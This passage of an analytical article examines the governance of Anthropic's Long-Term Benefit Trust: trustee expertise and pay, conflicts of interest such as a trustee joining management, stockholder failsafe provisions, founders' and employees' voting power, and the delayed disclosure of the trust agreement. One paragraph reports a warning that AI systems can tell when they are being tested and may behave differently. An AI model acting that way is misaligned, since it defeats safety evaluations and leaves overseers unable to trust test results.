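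Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such consequential decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He added that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either protect Anthropic's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Those doubts now apply directly only to Shah, since trustees elected the other three, though Shah was a trustee each time.

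Still, Bernanke's record doesn't show that the trustees can do without specialists. He had spent his academic career studying financial crises before he had to manage one, and he had hundreds of economists working for him. The trustees' right to request information is of little use unless one of them knows what to ask for. Stubbs comes closest to being that person. He has spent decades looking for hidden errors in measurements, which should help him notice when a safety test is too weak to support a reassuring conclusion. But Christiano has warned that AI systems can tell when they are being tested. They could then behave differently, a problem astronomers don't have with stars. Alignment researchers have studied that problem directly.

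Conflicts of interest may explain part of the gap. Many of the people who know most about alignment work for AI companies and own shares in them, or work for governments that test the companies' models. The rule against financial stakes excludes anyone who keeps shares in Anthropic, and Christiano's departure shows that a government job can also conflict with the role. But universities and independent nonprofits employ other candidates, and Anthropic found Christiano at one such nonprofit in 2023.

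The choice will matter more as the founders leave. While they remain, Anthropic's leaders include people who have worked on AI safety for a decade. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left and their special share has lapsed. The trustees would then choose most of the board without the founders' votes to balance their own, and would need to judge for themselves whether a candidate understands the technology's dangers.

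## Pay, financial interests and conflicts

When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said it had designed the arrangements to insulate trustees from financial interest in the company. Company directors, by contrast, often receive part of their pay in stock, which gives them a personal interest in the share price. Anthropic has since stated the rules for trustees in several documents, some much more exact than others.

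| Matter | Rule | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Trustees hold none | Announcement of Bernanke's appointment, July 2026 |
| Profits | Trustees take no share | Announcement of Bernanke's appointment, July 2026 |
| Pay | Trustees are "compensated only for their time and service" | Announcement of Bernanke's appointment, July 2026 |
| Financial interests in general | Trustees are "financially disinterested" | Announcement of the Trust, 2023, and the cover of the S-1 |
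| Other ties | Trustees are independent of management and investors | Announcement of Bernanke's appointment, July 2026 |
| Removal during a term | The announcements contain no rule | The trust agreement governs |

Anthropic's wording in July 2026 makes clear that trustees receive pay. Neither the company's announcements nor news reports on the S-1 give a figure. The trust agreement governs pay, so any published amount or formula should be there.

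Anthropic did not say who pays the trustees. The Trust's only known asset is a single share with no economic rights, so the money presumably comes from the company. That isn't a conflict in itself, since companies also pay the directors who oversee their managers. But the larger the fee is as a share of a trustee's income, the harder it is to give up in a dispute. It also matters who can raise or cut the fee. The four current trustees all have positions elsewhere, so they are less likely to depend on income from the Trust.

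More is known about the pay of the people the Trust is meant to hold accountable. Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprinted Reuters report on a draft of the filing.

The rule on other ties is the vaguest. In its announcements, Anthropic does not define independence from management or say whether a trustee may consult for the company or run an organization that does business with it. Stubbs had helped Harvard get access to Claude before he joined the Trust. This gave him no stake in Anthropic, and nothing in the published rules counts against it, but the rules do not make clear whether such work affects a trustee's independence.

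The trustees can remove a colleague by not renewing a one-year term. The announcements do not give Anthropic's board or managers the power to dismiss a trustee. Stockholders may be able to remove one indirectly, because a large enough majority of them can change the Trust's terms.

### Cuéllar's move to Anthropic

Cuéllar left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, in charge of its policy work, international engagement and relations with governments. Anthropic said the trustees would choose his successor in the normal way.

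When Anthropic announced Cuéllar's move, it did not say when the job talks began, whether he stayed out of the Trust's decisions during them, or whether he had to wait before starting. Anthropic's 2023 description of the Trust included no rule on trustees who seek or accept work with the company. The trust agreement may contain such a rule, but the announcement did not mention one.

Cuéllar did not break the published rules, which bar trustees from owning a stake in Anthropic, because he left the Trust before joining the company. The concern is the period before he left, since the prospect of a salary can influence a trustee's judgment as much as owning shares. A trustee hoping for an executive job has a reason to please the chief executive, yet trustees elect and can remove most of the directors who oversee the chief executive.

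While Cuéllar was a trustee, the Trust appointed Liddell and Narasimhan to Anthropic's board and elected Bernanke as a trustee. It also had a board seat to fill after Kreps resigned in May. There is no evidence that Cuéllar was discussing a job at any of these times, or that such talks affected a vote. Anthropic could remove most of the doubt by publishing the date the talks started.

Other overseers work under stricter rules. US executive branch officials must stay out of matters that affect a company they are negotiating with for a job. Since 2002, US law has generally barred an accounting firm from auditing a public company if the company's finance chief worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year. Either kind of rule would suit the Trust. Recusal would protect decisions made during job talks, and a waiting period would make a trustee less likely to start such talks.

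Matheny left the Trust to avoid a conflict of interest, and Christiano left to work in government. Cuéllar, however, joined Anthropic's management, which the Trust is supposed to be independent of.

Some points count in Cuéllar's favor. When he became a trustee, he had already announced that he would step down from Carnegie in July, as Anthropic said at the time, so a change of job was expected. He also had a professorship at Stanford and did not need a job at Anthropic. A company that says it wants to serve the public may also be better run with a former trustee among its executives.

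Still, the Trust lost the newcomer with the closest connection to AI safety, and the move showed future trustees that a senior job at Anthropic is possible. The company's chief executive, who has a say in hiring executives, is also one of the people the trustees must consult before electing a new trustee. A published waiting period would occasionally delay a hire, but would otherwise do Anthropic little harm.

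### Money that goes to trustees' employers

A ban on owning stock does not cover gifts to the organization a trustee runs. The issue first arose over the founding trustees' ties to effective altruism, which TheWrap pointed out in 2023. Some of those ties were only shared ideas, but others involved money. Dustin Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, was the main funder of Open Philanthropy, a major donor to Robinson's Centre for Effective Altruism.

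Robinson owned nothing in Anthropic, but his organization relied on a donor, Moskovitz, whose wealth included a stake in the company. It is hard to tell how much this mattered. The stake was a small part of Moskovitz's wealth at the time, and his giving did not depend on it. Robinson has since left the Trust, so this concern has faded.

The amount of money nonprofits could receive from Anthropic's success has meanwhile grown enormously. On 18 October 2026 the company announced the Public Benefit Fund. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to the Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. Anthropic said the Fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or give money directly to groups of people, such as workers harmed by AI.

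Lichtenberg puts the Fund's holding at 846.8 million shares. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported as expected in late October, 5% of the company would be worth about $75 billion. The seven co-founders have also each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million shares, so their pledges would together be worth roughly $120 billion at the same valuation.

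All four trustees work at institutions that accept donations, and Shah and Fontaine, who run theirs, are responsible for fundraising. A global health charity like Shah's is an obvious candidate for money from the Fund, which wants to make large gifts to nonprofits. The trustees elect most of the board that decides whether the Fund gets more shares, so Shah helps choose directors who could increase the money available to organizations like his.

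This is a potential conflict, not evidence that any trustee's employer has received or been promised such a gift. Kahn notes that the Fund is separate from the Trust. However, Anthropic wholly owns the Fund, so the people the trustees oversee could still influence its gifts.

Nasdaq has a test for this problem among company directors. A director who is an executive of a charity does not count as independent if the company's payments to that charity in a year exceed 5% of the charity's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more. The test does not apply to trustees, since they aren't on the board. Anthropic has promised not to use the Fund's shares for lobbying or political gifts. It could make a similar promise about gifts to trustees' employers, or at least publish every such gift.

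### How others can change the Trust

In 2023 Anthropic expected most changes to the Trust to need the agreement of the trustees and of either the board or the other stockholders. But it also created what it called "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the Trust gained more board seats.

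Anthropic did not publish the percentages needed to amend the Trust. The Longterm Wiki, a reference site that checks its entries by machine, gives partial information for the period before November 2025. One way to amend the Trust then required 75% of the voting power, excluding nonvoting preferred stock and the Trust's own shares. The other, which the site's check noted was missing when it rated the 75% figure only partly correct, required majorities of the founders' stock and of the preferred stock. This second route could have been easier, since the founders and the main investors might have agreed while many other stockholders objected.

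The September 2026 certificate of incorporation appears to protect the Trust better. loops found nothing in it that would let other stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any way of dismantling the Trust had to be in the trust agreement. That fits with the failsafe, because stockholders who cannot take the Class T stock away from the Trust might still be able to rewrite the rules on who controls the Trust and what it may do with that stock.

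In a 2024 post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. He was also troubled that, according to the lawyers' account, groups of long-standing stockholders had the right to enforce the trust agreement.

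The failsafe could influence the trustees even if stockholders never used it. For example, the trustees might want to replace directors who plan to release a dangerous but profitable model, but decide not to try because they know investors could quickly gather the votes to strip them of their power. How likely that is depends almost entirely on the voting threshold and on who owns the stock, and outsiders could not judge the threshold.

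Anthropic had given its answer before Stein-Perlman wrote. It called the Trust an experiment, and said that people rarely get something like this right on the first try. Trustees might be incompetent or misunderstand their job, and there would be no remedy if only they could change the structure. But Anthropic also recognized that somebody might get around the Trust when the stakes were high. As a compromise, it made changes easier early on and harder later. Morley and colleagues gave the same reason, that the need for commitment would grow as the company's technology became more powerful.

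This is a good argument for having some way to correct the Trust, but not for giving that power to stockholders. Anthropic created the Trust because stockholders' interests can differ from the public's. A court or an outside regulator could remove a failing trustee without that conflict, though investors might have been less willing to invest on those terms. The argument also doesn't justify keeping the percentages private. If anything, publishing them would have helped Anthropic, provided they were high.

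Other writers have treated the failsafe as a serious weakness in an otherwise good design. Fortune (2026) described a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement, a power Fortune called a "kill switch".

### The founders' and employees' votes

The public offering changed who would have to agree to override the Trust. In addition to the founders' Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote, Anthropic introduced Class E stock for other employees. Class E has no economic rights and votes only on certain matters. In September, before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' votes as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Popular AI later said they covered "specified protections".

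Mowshowitz went further and concluded from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He does not say in his summary what share of employees would have to agree. Anthropic gives no threshold on the S-1's cover either, where it only outlines the classes of stock. His wording implies that the founders cannot overrule the Trust alone, which would make the employees a check on them.

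If this reading is right, the danger that Stein-Perlman described has changed. Outside investors can no longer win an ordinary vote against united founders, however many of the publicly traded Class A shares they own, and strategic partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting stock. If the old 75% test still applied and counted the Class F share, the founders would need about half of the Class A votes to meet it, and nobody could meet it without the founders.

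This power is probably safer with the founders than it would be with outside investors. The founders wrote the company's mission and have pledged to give away most of their shares. But they also run the company, and the Trust exists to hold the company's leaders to that mission. If a dispute were serious enough to make the trustees replace the board, it would very likely be with the founders.

Employees also have conflicting interests. Many understand the models' dangers better than any trustee, and some joined because of those dangers. Many also own Anthropic stock and would lose money if the trustees slowed the company down. Staff can defeat a board even without special shares. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Anthropic's employees would have that kind of influence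 even without Class E, which adds a formal vote.

If the founders cannot reach a majority on how to vote the Class F share, its votes generally follow those of Class A stockholders. Public investors, who normally cannot affect the result, could then decide a general vote. Anthropic has not said in its announcements whether this would also apply to a vote to override the Trust.

Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the Trust loses all its stock. According to KSL, the company said in the S-1 that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Class T stock, directors would still have to follow the company's provisions on its public benefit purpose. That would give the public some protection, but, as before the Trust existed, no independent body could replace directors who neglected the public's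 interests.

### What was secret before October 2026

Critics of the Trust's secrecy were right that its most important document was not public. For three years, outsiders had Anthropic's announcement, its lawyers' summary and copies of the certificate of incorporation from Delaware's records, but not the trust agreement, which contains the rules on pay, removal and amendment. The law did not require the Trust to publish anything. As late as 22 October 2026, in the article that Bilanz republished, Francis called the Trust opaque and wrote that its provisions remained undisclosed.

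Four days later Anthropic filed the S-1, which included the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits. The filing also made public the final terms of the Class E and Class F stock and the plan for losing the Class T stock. Journalists had obtained some of the founders' terms from a draft in September, but nobody outside the company could check them against an official document until the S-1 was filed.

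Anthropic had little choice about the timing, because a company selling shares to the public in the United States must file the documents that define stockholders' rights. loops had expected this and thought a delay of a month or two was "not that bad", but argued that Anthropic should already have published the agreement. The longer delay is harder to defend, because the Trust gained its majority of board seats in April 2026 and for six months could control the board of one of the world's most valuable companies under an agreement the public could not read.

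The exhibits also cannot show how people have used the rules. Anthropic has not published the trustees' votes, any recusals, or the dates of Cuéllar's job discussions, and the trust agreement would not contain them.
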